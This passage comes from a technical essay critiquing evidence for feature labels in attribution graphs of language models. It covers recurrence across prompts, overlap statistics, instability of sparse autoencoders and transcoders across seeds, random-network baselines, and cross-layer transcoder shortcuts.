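I would expect that to happen if the label is right, but it is less impressive than it sounds.

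For interventions of this kind, the researchers searched for the multipliers that worked best, trying 1 to 30 on the cluster expected to help and −30 to −1 on a competing "Men" cluster that copies the word from the prompt. With so many settings, some success is likely, and a strong enough push towards "women" would produce that word, a result consistent with several different labels for the cluster.

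Harrasse and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the language swap in Haiku. In their own models, they found early features that indicate the output language in contexts such as an antonym prompt with an open quotation mark, but these features weren't consistently present in other contexts. The output language was mostly determined by late features that are active on much of the text in a language.

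### Words that a model is about to write

A planning feature is a harder case, since its label refers to a word that isn't in the text yet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Steering at other positions had no such effect.

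They then injected a "rabbit" or a "green" feature at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead, which would fit a feature for the animal better than one for the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the dictionary lacks the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

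Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A model's internal representation of a future word or concept must cause the model to produce that word more than one token later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that let the future word fit (backward planning). If an "Austin" feature is active after "The capital of Texas", and removing it stops the model from saying "Austin" later, the feature meets only the first condition, because the next word would be "is" with or without it.

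The study tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). Its main task uses prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. A feature counts as a planned-word feature if it is active on the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or has that word in at least five of its ten top passages. This rule gives a separate prediction for each prompt without anyone having to interpret the graph first.

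| Task | Prompts | How well the models did | Effect of intervening on the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | 14B found over 80% of the "an" cases; 0.6B and 1.7B always chose "a" | Clear where "an" was right, almost none where "a" was right |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | Perfect from 8B up; smaller models mostly missed "is" | Clear where "is" was right, almost none for "are" |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | 411 | No model found more than 60% of the "la" cases | Little |
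| Chinese measure words | 10 | Not a test of ability, as some prompts have no single correct answer | Swaps gave the expected word in 20% to 52% of cases, rising with size |

On the "a" or "an" task, Hanna and Ameisen removed the features on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had failed. Removal made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplication made it much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail but seem to have part of the same mechanism. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random features that were active on the last token. Removing these occasionally did harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

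The effect for "a" is nearly absent because the models output "a" by default. A correctly labelled feature can therefore be present on a whole class of prompts and hardly affect the next word. The Spanish failure looks different, because the models had few active planned-word features even though the prompts have almost the same format as the English ones.

Rhyming couplets, the task closest to Lindsey and colleagues' poems, gave mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models from one rhyme to another at the end of the first line. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the lines written under steering and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original beginning did. They made little difference, so the features changed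 the wording of the line without clearly preparing for the rhyme.

Some couplet graphs of the larger models contained features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night". Hanna and Ameisen used these features to steer the models as they continued the openings of simple children's stories, then checked whether the output contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted its earlier words to fit. Even with the 14B model, only 10% of outputs met all three requirements. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, without a single circuit for all tasks.

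### Case studies that worked

Hanna and Ameisen report results over whole sets of prompts, so readers can see the failures too. The case studies of Haiku, in contrast, are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call the cases they highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample" and offer them as existence proofs.

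This selection only slightly weakens the evidence that a mechanism exists. The year in the *Polymer* citation did change to 1998, and failures on other prompts wouldn't change that. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to settle on a case before running these experiments, so the results could still have contradicted their interpretations.

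The selection matters much more for how far to trust the next recurring feature. Suppose half of all features that seem to keep their role are labeled correctly, and researchers publish only the cases that an intervention confirms. Readers would see much the same series of successes as they would if nine in ten labels were right, so the published cases do little to show how often labels are right. The figure of a quarter doesn't show this either, because it counts prompts that yielded insight. A graph can be unhelpful even when all its labels are right, for instance because the interesting step happens in attention.

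### Prompts that separate a label from its rivals

The "_6 + _9" feature could instead represent "the sum ends in 5". The 10,000 written sums can distinguish these meanings because they include sums like 32 + 43, which end in 5 without adding a 6 and a 9. The swap in the citation can't distinguish them by itself, because replacing an "ends in 5" feature with an "ends in 8" feature would also change 1995 to 1998. The feature's weak direct effect on the output is some evidence that it doesn't simply promote a 5. A better test would use a journal for which calculating the year from the volume number and founding year involves adding final digits of 2 and 3.

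In the antonym experiments, a feature might respond to any question about how two words are related. This is plausible because the encoder vectors of the antonym and synonym features all point in broadly similar directions. But the two groups had different enough effects that swapping them turned antonyms into synonyms. This supports what the labels say about the features' effects on output, but doesn't establish how selectively the features respond to input.

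Hanna and Ameisen ran the most direct test of a rival explanation, that an "accountant" feature might raise "an" without any planning, simply because its direction resembles that of the word "an". They boosted the planned-word features while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. The benefit disappeared, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. They also steered with these features on the children's stories, where the planned word often appeared but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. This counts against the rival reading of the features as "say 'an'". It also shows that their influence on the article, which recurred across many prompts in the original task, largely failed to carry over to another kind of text.

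A feature's label can also fail when only one number in the prompt changes. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, examines how GPT-2 Small, an older model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible completion gives a later year. The researchers chose influential features from this prompt's attribution graph, then varied the first year over about 100 prompts and calculated which years each feature directly promotes.

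The effect of the top feature for the answer "18" is better described as "say a large number" than as "greater than". It favoured nearly the same years whatever the first year was, above all those over 60, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. It had looked like a "greater than" feature because its top passages were lists of dates in which it was active on the larger years, and because it favoured years after 12 on the original prompt. Another feature had an effect only when the first year was 1711, although its top passages contained many other numbers. Goodfire measured only direct effects, and the features may behave differently in combination. The researchers suggest that selecting features over several prompts might have excluded some of the distracting ones.

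## Measuring how often features and their roles recur

Goodfire suggests choosing features by their behaviour over several prompts. This requires a way to tell whether two graphs contain the same feature and whether it does the same thing in both. Birardi and Paulo measured how often each happens in Gemma-2-2B, using four kinds of question. Two graphs for the same kind of question shared roughly half their features, and between 48% and 77% of the shared features kept their role. These figures are weaker evidence about labels than they seem, because of which graphs they compare and what counts as keeping a role.

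### Matching features between graphs

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at one token position, so a feature that is active on both "capital" and "state" appears as two nodes. Rewording the prompt can shift the tokens, so a node at position five in one graph may have no counterpart at position five in the other. But if both graphs use the same dictionary, each feature has the same layer and number in both. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) therefore tracks features instead of nodes, adding up each feature's scores over all the positions where it occurs.

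Each graph then becomes a set of features. The usual measure of how much two sets $A$ and $B$ overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the graph for Dallas has six nodes: feature 1 at two positions, and features 2, 3, 4 and 5 at one position each. Collapsing the positions gives the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. If the graph for Oakland gives {1, 2, 3, 6}, the two graphs share three of their six distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5.

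An overlap of 0.5 is higher than it sounds, because two graphs with equally many features must share two thirds of them to reach it. Unequal sizes lower the maximum, so a graph with 200 features can overlap by at most 0.5 with one that has 400. Birardi and Paulo drop features with little influence, which leaves between 200 and 700 in each graph in their batch experiments.

The index does not account for position or strength. A feature that is active on "Dallas" in one graph and on "is" in the other still counts as shared, and a feature that barely passed the pruning threshold counts as much as the most influential one in the graph. Because the index measures only recurrence, measuring role consistency also requires a description of what each feature does.

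### Signatures from probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo describe each feature using four or five probe prompts per graph. A language model writes these prompts about the main concepts in the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". For each feature, they record the token where its activation peaks in each probe prompt, then summarize the results in a short signature. The signature includes how often the peak falls on the same token, how many different tokens it falls on, how often it falls on a function word like "is" or "the", and how concentrated the activation is.

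Fixed rules turn the signature into a role. Birardi and Paulo apply them in the order below and stop at the first that fits.

| Role | Rule | How the feature gets its name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The same token is the peak on at least 80% of probe prompts, and there is only one distinct peak token | The token, e.g. "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks fall on function words at least 90% of the time and are much higher there than on content words; layer 7 or later | A content word near the peak, usually the next one |
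| Relationship | Activation spreads over much of the prompt | The content word with the highest activation, plus "related" |
| Concept | Layer 3 or earlier, or peaks fall on content words at least half the time, or function words have no clear lead | The content word with the highest activation |

They exclude features that fit none of these. Their depth condition for "Say X" features is loose. They describe such features as sitting in the later half of the network, but a cutoff at layer 7 admits most of the model's 26 layers.

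The layer-20 feature that looks like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt got its label, "Say (capital)", from its activity on five probe prompts. It is visibly active on only two of them. Its activation reaches 26.3 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The other prompt is about a city that serves as the seat of government, and there the feature is active on "as the" and more strongly on "is the", just before "capital city".

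The feature doesn't activate on the remaining three probe prompts, which also contain "is", so it isn't a detector for "is". One of the three ends in "is Dallas". Dallas is a city but not a state capital, so the lack of activation there also counts against "say a city".

The label "Say (capital)" is less well supported. Birardi and Paulo write that the active tokens all come immediately before the word "capital", but only the most strongly active one does. In the sentence about Texas, the active token comes before "Austin". A label such as "a capital is about to be mentioned, by name or description" would fit the activations better.

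The "is Dallas" sentence separated two labels more or less by luck. Birardi and Paulo note that their probe prompts are all positive variations on the original prompt. They expect near-misses, which differ from the original in one concept the model might confuse, to separate labels much better.

The roles don't depend much on the exact thresholds, since shifting any of the four main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But the roles are coarse, so a feature can change its behaviour noticeably and stay within one role. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 signatures, three methods of choosing the number of groups suggested 8, 10 and 13.

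They also describe a filter that drops any feature whose role or name holds on fewer than 60% of its probe prompts. Friedman and Song, who adapted the procedure, report that the released code behind the published tables doesn't contain this filter. If so, the counts below include unstable features, which makes roles look less consistent than they would with the filter.

### How much graphs overlap

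The four kinds of question ask for the capital of the state a city is in, the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. The column for equal graphs converts each overlap into the share of one graph's features that would also appear in another graph of the same size.

| Domain | Pairs of graphs | Mean overlap | Shared, if graphs are equal in size | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
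|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 63% | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 47% | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 53% | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

Birardi and Paulo present this as a test of rewording, but their pair counts don't fit the method they describe. They say they wrote five differently worded prompts for each entity, all calling for the same answer, and checked whether the same features appeared. Five wordings make ten pairs, so 50 states would give 500 pairs. The reported count is 1,225, which is exactly the number of pairs that 50 different states can form. The other counts likewise match the number of pairs among 21, 14 and 12 entities, and 50, 21, 14 and 12 add up to the 97 entities they report.

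So the overlaps almost certainly compare different entities, such as Dallas with Oakland. They are evidence that the model uses shared machinery for all questions of one kind, but they can't show that a "Texas" feature recurs when someone rephrases a question about Texas. If that label is right and the feature responds to nothing else, it should usually be missing from the Oakland graph. A very high overlap would therefore be evidence against labels that name an entity.

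The figures by layer fit this reading. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular words, and prompts built on one template share nearly all their words. Late layers contain more of the features that promote a specific answer, and the overlap is smaller there. Paintings are an exception, with slightly more overlap in middle layers than in early ones, and Birardi and Paulo have no explanation for this.

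All four overlaps are significantly above chance, but that is easy to achieve if chance means drawing features at random. The dictionary has about 2.5 million features, so two random sets of 500 would share 0.1 features on average. The 95% confidence interval for the states, 0.462 to 0.468, is too narrow if it treats the pairs as independent, because each state's graph appears in 49 of them.

Birardi and Paulo also report how consistently individual features activate across variants of a prompt. A feature's activation peaked on the same token in 85–98% of cases, depending on the domain, and on the same type of token (function or content word) in 93–99%. This is closer to the evidence needed to label a feature, but it again concerns only where features are active.

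### Whether shared features keep their role

For each feature that appears in two graphs, Birardi and Paulo checked which supernode their rules had put it in. "Same" means the feature was in the same supernode in both graphs. "Regrouped" means it was in a different supernode that corresponds to the new entity, and "inconsistent" means the two supernodes have unrelated meanings. The last two columns give the share of a graph's total influence that comes from features in the "same" group.

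| Domain | Same | Regrouped | Inconsistent | Influence of "same" features, all layers | Late layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% | 53.0% | 16.3% |
| Books | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| Products | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 42.2% | 10.3% |
| Paintings | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% | 35.9% | 9.2% |

Outside books, a clear majority of shared features keep their supernode, but Birardi and Paulo report that these are usually features for copulas, prepositions and the task itself. One example would be a feature active on the word "capital" in every state's prompt. Its recurrence supports its label, but few people would have doubted that label after one graph. The labels that need support, such as "say Austin", belong mostly to features in late layers, where features that keep their supernode account for only 4–16% of the influence.

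Some of the agreement comes from the method. The printed examples for Dallas, Wilmington and Warwick each use five probe prompts, two of which are identical across all three. A feature that responds mainly to those two will get nearly the same signature for every state, whatever it does elsewhere.

These roles also cover only half of a feature's role in an attribution graph. The rules use activations on probe prompts, not edges, so "same" doesn't mean that a feature has the same effect on the answer.

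Birardi and Paulo think the high rate of inconsistency for books likely reflects the limits of their keyword matching on literary names such as "Anna Karenina". That is plausible, because a matcher that fails to recognise a name would count an appropriate change as an unrelated one. But correcting such errors would only move features from "inconsistent" to "regrouped". If the "same" column is right, more than half the shared features in books still changed supernode, compared with under a quarter for the states.

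### Features that change their names

This analysis began with a comparison between Dallas and Oakland. The two graphs share 148 of 265 features, an overlap of 0.56, which Birardi and Paulo place at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of states. Of the 148 shared features, 119 are in the same supernode in both graphs and 29 are in different ones.

Birardi and Paulo describe 27 of the 29 changes as appropriate to the entity. The ones they list are these:

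| In the Dallas graph | In the Oakland graph | Features |
|---|---|---|
| "Say (Austin)" | "Say (Sacramento)" | 15 |
| "Texas" | "California" | 4 |
| "Dallas" | "Oakland" | 3 |
| "Say (Texas)" | "Say (California)" | 2 |
| "Austin" | "Sacramento" | 1 |

The list adds up to 25, so the 27 is probably a mistake. Subtracting 25 from 29 leaves four, which matches the number of changes they call genuinely inconsistent.

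I think the largest group of the other changes is closer to refuting the labels than to supporting them, although calling the changes appropriate suggests otherwise. A feature's decoder vectors are fixed, so when it is active it directly pushes the next-token scores in the same direction in both graphs, though the strength can differ. It can't directly promote Austin specifically on one prompt and Sacramento specifically on the other. It might promote both, along with other capitals, or it might have little direct effect on either and act through later features that select the city.

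The naming rule explains why the name changes even if the feature stays the same. When a "Say X" feature peaks on "is", its name comes from the next content word, which is "Austin" in a probe prompt about Texas and "Sacramento" in one about California. A feature for "say a capital" would therefore get both names. Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph, which uses a different dictionary, has such a "say capital city" feature, which activates on small words before locations and promotes tokens such as "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra".

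On this reading, the Oakland graph shows that "say Austin" was too narrow and gives some support to "say a capital". The four features whose names changed from "Texas" to "California" may similarly respond to names of states in general. A table that counts such changes as consistency hides this information, which also matters for Birardi and Paulo's entity swaps because they use these names to choose which features to suppress and amplify.

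Pairs of graphs are poor evidence for choosing between a broad and a narrow label. With all 50 graphs, one could list every name a feature receives. If the name is repeatedly "Say X", where X is the answer in each graph, the broad label is better. A feature that is called "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and is absent from the graphs of other states would be a much better candidate for the narrow label.

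### Rewarding breadth, and discounting it

Friedman and Song look for features that change between attribution graphs, rather than features that recur. They edit one fact in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They build a graph before and after the edit, using the same dictionary, and score each feature by how much its activation and influence changed.

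To avoid depending on one prompt, their software can repeat this over $m$ wordings of the same fact. Let $\Phi_i(p)$ be the score of feature $i$ on prompt $p$, summed over positions and divided by that prompt's median. The combined score is a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The power mean of a feature's scores across wordings, with exponent $\rho$, favors features that move on many wordings when $\rho = 1/2$ and features with a high peak on any one wording when $\rho = 2$. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, the power mean is 1 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. With $\rho = 2$, it is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

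Before combining the scores, the software discards any feature whose activation rises on some wordings and falls on others. This is a sensible minimal test of role consistency, but it compares only the direction of the change in activation, so a feature can pass even if its effect on the answer reverses. The final ranking also doesn't show how common the discarded features were. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it.

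In one study of 25 factual edits, recurrence across unrelated facts turned out to be a warning sign. The study recorded which features were among the 15 most affected by each edit. One feature at layer 18, which promotes French word fragments and is highly active on "Grand Palais at Paris", appeared in four edits, exactly the ones about French facts. Other features appeared in 12, 11 and 5 unrelated edits, and the passages that activated them most had no recognisable theme. Two of these features were in the layers that the edit changes, at the last token of the edited subject, which suggests that they respond to the editing itself.

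Friedman and Song advise readers to discount features that recur so widely. The French feature is convincing as much because of where it was absent as because of where it appeared, though four edits is a small sample. A plain overlap measure like the Jaccard index doesn't capture this, because it gives a feature found in every graph the same weight as one found only where its label predicts.

### A shared core in graphs for concepts

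Attribution graphs can explain outputs other than the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations (unrelated to probe prompts). They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and built graphs for 100 prompts per concept in Gemma-2-2B.

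The graphs varied a lot from prompt to prompt, but some features recurred. Palit and colleagues found that the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They conclude that many different circuits converge on one shared core.

This is partly due to how the features were selected. The prediction used only whether each feature was present on each prompt, and a feature that is almost never present can't predict much about 100 prompts. Selecting good predictors would therefore favour features that appear often, even if there were no core. The factor of 6 to 21 is hard to interpret without a comparison to equally common features.

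The individual features are more instructive, since several recur a lot without their labels becoming any clearer:

- A layer-0 feature appears in roughly half the toxicity graphs, where Palit and colleagues describe it as encoding expletives and slurs. The same feature appears in 87 of 100 sentiment graphs, where they describe it as the register of film reviews. It is about equally active on positive and negative reviews.
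- A layer-11 feature appears in 71 reasoning graphs and in no graph for questions that need only memory. Its top passages contain comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it seems to detect the form of a question. An appendix gives the same description and examples for a different feature at layer 0.
- A layer-1 feature appears in 49 of 100 truthfulness graphs. In different places, Palit and colleagues describe it as responding to names and academic institutions, to attributed factual claims in an encyclopedic style, and to French names and text.

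The reasoning feature is the most worrying of these. It recurs often and separates the two sets of questions perfectly, which is about as strong as evidence from recurrence gets, yet it appears to track a surface property that only one set has. A broader label for the layer-0 feature might cover both slurs and film reviews, but neither of the labels given would have predicted the other set of graphs.

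The feature sets for different concepts overlapped little. The mean Jaccard index for truthfulness and reasoning, the two most closely related concepts, stayed below 0.07 in every combination of layers. But each concept has its own dataset, so the low overlap could reflect different kinds of text as much as different concepts. Palit and colleagues also point out that counting only whether a feature is present ignores how active it is, and so misses concepts that depend on the level of activity.

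The features that recur in these graphs are evidence mainly about what the model detects. When Palit and colleagues removed the features found only in the concept graph and not in the next-token graph, the probe's score changed, but the top next token stayed the same on every prompt for three of the concepts. For truthfulness, it changed on a quarter of the prompts. Even a well-labelled core of such features would give little reason to label any of them "say X".

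### Annotating graphs automatically

Comparing roles across hundreds of graphs is too much work to do by hand, and activation signatures leave out the output. Arora and colleagues' method in *ADAG* includes both sides. For two units on one prompt, they calculate how similar their dependence on the input tokens is ($a$) and how similar their contributions to the candidate outputs are ($c$). They set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

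$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Two units with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ get a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, so units must score high on both measures to count as similar. Arora and colleagues chose this formula because they often saw units with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions. When they sorted the units from the capitals task into 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs. With standard k-means clustering on the same information, the figure was 14.4%.

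The similarity score for two units is an average over all prompts on which both survive pruning, so they generally have to behave alike repeatedly to end up in one supernode. But if both survive on only one prompt, their score comes from that prompt alone, with no penalty for the lack of evidence. The groups also aren't sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much better units fit their own group than the nearest other group, sorting the units into 16 groups scored 0.07 and sorting them into 64 scored 0.19.

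Descriptions written by language models predicted the input side about as well as human descriptions did, with an average correlation of 0.77, and the output side clearly better, with an average of 0.81.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler procedure, in which GPT-5 mini reads text descriptions of the 50 most influential features in a graph and proposes supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and then merges or drops supernodes. On 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand, a judge model was given a supernode's description and had to pick its one member out of ten features. It was right 81–83% of the time for automatic supernodes of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human ones. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

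This made it easy to check whether the two-step path from the Dallas example recurs. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 100 questions about capitals, 50 for US states and 50 for countries, and looked for a supernode for the intermediate state or country. The pipeline found such a supernode in 97 of the 100 graphs. They inspected the other three and found that two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none after pruning.

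That is strong evidence that the intermediate step is common, at least on one template. But the features that carry out the step differ from prompt to prompt, with "Texas" features for Dallas and "Alabama" features for Birmingham, so the 97 is little evidence of whether any one feature keeps its role. The labels may also be more accurate than the feature descriptions justify. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's top three predictions, and could presumably name Dallas's state without the descriptions. Its instructions were to take names from the feature descriptions, not the prompt, but it may not have followed them.

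Switching off the intermediate supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, including on prompts where the model's first choice was wrong. The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because removing almost any influential group might lower the probability. It shows that the group helps with the answer, which is some evidence for the label "Texas", but a group for "Texas or its neighbours" could have the same effect.

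How often a step seems to recur also depends on the units in the graph. Patel and colleagues repeated the annotation on the same 100 questions, using raw MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. GPT-5 mini could place 60% of the transcoder features in a supernode, but only 22% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode but the neuron graph did not, even though both graphs describe the same model answering the same question.

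## How a feature can recur although its label is wrong

Anything that all the graphs in a study share can produce the same wrong reading in each of them. They usually share the dictionary, the replacement model built from it, frozen attention, a prompt template, and whoever writes the labels. A hundred more transcoder graphs would probably have contained many supernodes like "Vermont", but they wouldn't have settled whether transcoder features or neurons describe the model better.

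### One dictionary serves every graph

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and a different random seed leads to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features turned up again under another seed. Small dictionaries agree more. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match under another seed, against 55% in a dictionary of 32,768. (The larger one also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the whole explanation.)

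Transcoders have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that about 9,800 of the 32,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in another trained with a different seed. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 (about 2%) did. Of the matched features, 78% in the small transcoder and 48% in the large one were near-copies of a single MLP neuron.

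A feature could have a sensible label and the same role in fifty graphs, yet be missing from the dictionary from another training run. This wouldn't prove the label wrong. If a model stores several related concepts in one plane, many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well, and each training run may produce a different pair. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this on artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

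Across 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, differing only in the seed, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features mattered much less to the model. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for how rarely they are active, still damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features were also more often about fragments of words.

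The best reply to the worry about seeds is that attribution graphs select for influence, so the features in them are probably more reproducible than the average feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support this for late layers, where near-copies of neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in graphs from all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers the share was at most a third.

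The obvious check is to train a second dictionary and see whether it contains a feature with the same role, since good scores for the first dictionary don't show that its features will reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and looked for each feature in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a strict match, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did.

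Training a second dictionary from a different random seed mostly catches errors specific to one training run. Both dictionaries minimise the same training objective, so if that objective favours a cue word over the abstract concept that goes with it, as in Ma and colleagues' model of reasoning features, both will tend to learn the cue word instead of the concept.

### Good labels for an untrained network

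A dictionary full of features with clear, accurate descriptions may not have captured anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then judged from the description alone whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the feature.

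For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored clearly better. The scores came close to chance only in a control that gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred, which removed even the identity of the word.

A network with random weights still carries information about which words are in the text, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised models differed in how widely each feature's activation spread over distinct tokens, which they measured as an entropy. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, so the features in randomised models never became more abstract.

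The weakest kind of recurrence, in which a feature is active on many prompts, can occur even in a network that has learned nothing about their subject. In a randomised network, a feature for the token "capital" could be active on every prompt about state capitals and have a label that passes the automatic test. Attribution graphs are less prone to this error because a randomised network doesn't answer "Austin". But a trained model's graph could still contain a similar word feature, labelled as if it represented more than the word.

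*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. These SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on tests of how well the model still predicts text. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random start did about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. Even when a probe could use the five best features for a concept, the random baselines trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3–8%.

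Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, but the feature descriptions could still score highly. Reproducibility across seeds therefore distinguishes the trained model from the random one, which description scores don't. Anyone who cites a description score in support of a label should also report the score that the same procedure gives on a randomised copy of the model.

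### A different route to the same answer

Even a reproducible dictionary can describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. A small network with hand-set weights makes this easy to see, because there is no doubt about how it works. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

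ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $e + f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one does, $i = 0$. The first step computes the two XORs from the inputs, and the second computes the answer from the XORs.

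Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 inputs to a two-layer network that evaluates a logical expression containing XORs. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Four more activated when one of the XORs was false. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table, whereas a per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

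The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. In a common version, the penalty for each active feature grows with the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Two features that each write one vector of norm 1 incur a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature that writes both vectors incurs $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Over $n$ layers, the penalty is $n$ for separate features and $\sqrt{n}$ for a single feature. If the penalty only counts active features, the extra vectors add nothing to it.

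Every graph from this CLT would show inputs leading straight to the answer. Someone who labelled one of its features "sets the final answer directly" would see it in that role whenever it was active, and would be wrong about the network every time. Steering might not reveal the mistake either, because if the intervention writes all of the feature's decoder vectors into the network, one of them supplies the answer without the second-layer neuron. Removing that neuron from the real network does reveal the mistake, because then nothing computes $i$.

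The evidence that this happens in language models is preliminary. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On a few dozen prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers of the CLT made nearly all of the contribution to the top output, while per-layer transcoders at all depths contributed. Different teams trained the Gemma CLT and per-layer transcoders, so their training may account for some of the difference.

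In one case study, Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence from memory with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had the same effect with an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, where the output features drew mostly on features for individual tokens in the first two layers. The per-layer graph suggests that the model uses general grammar with a correction for this text, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, but the interventions give some reason to prefer the grammar account.

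Earlier research on how GPT-2 Small handles the "war lasted from" prompt had found neurons that suppress years before the start date and promote later ones. Goodfire's CLT features only partly resembled these neurons. Besides the "say a large number" feature, they included one, ranked 14th of 137, that favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

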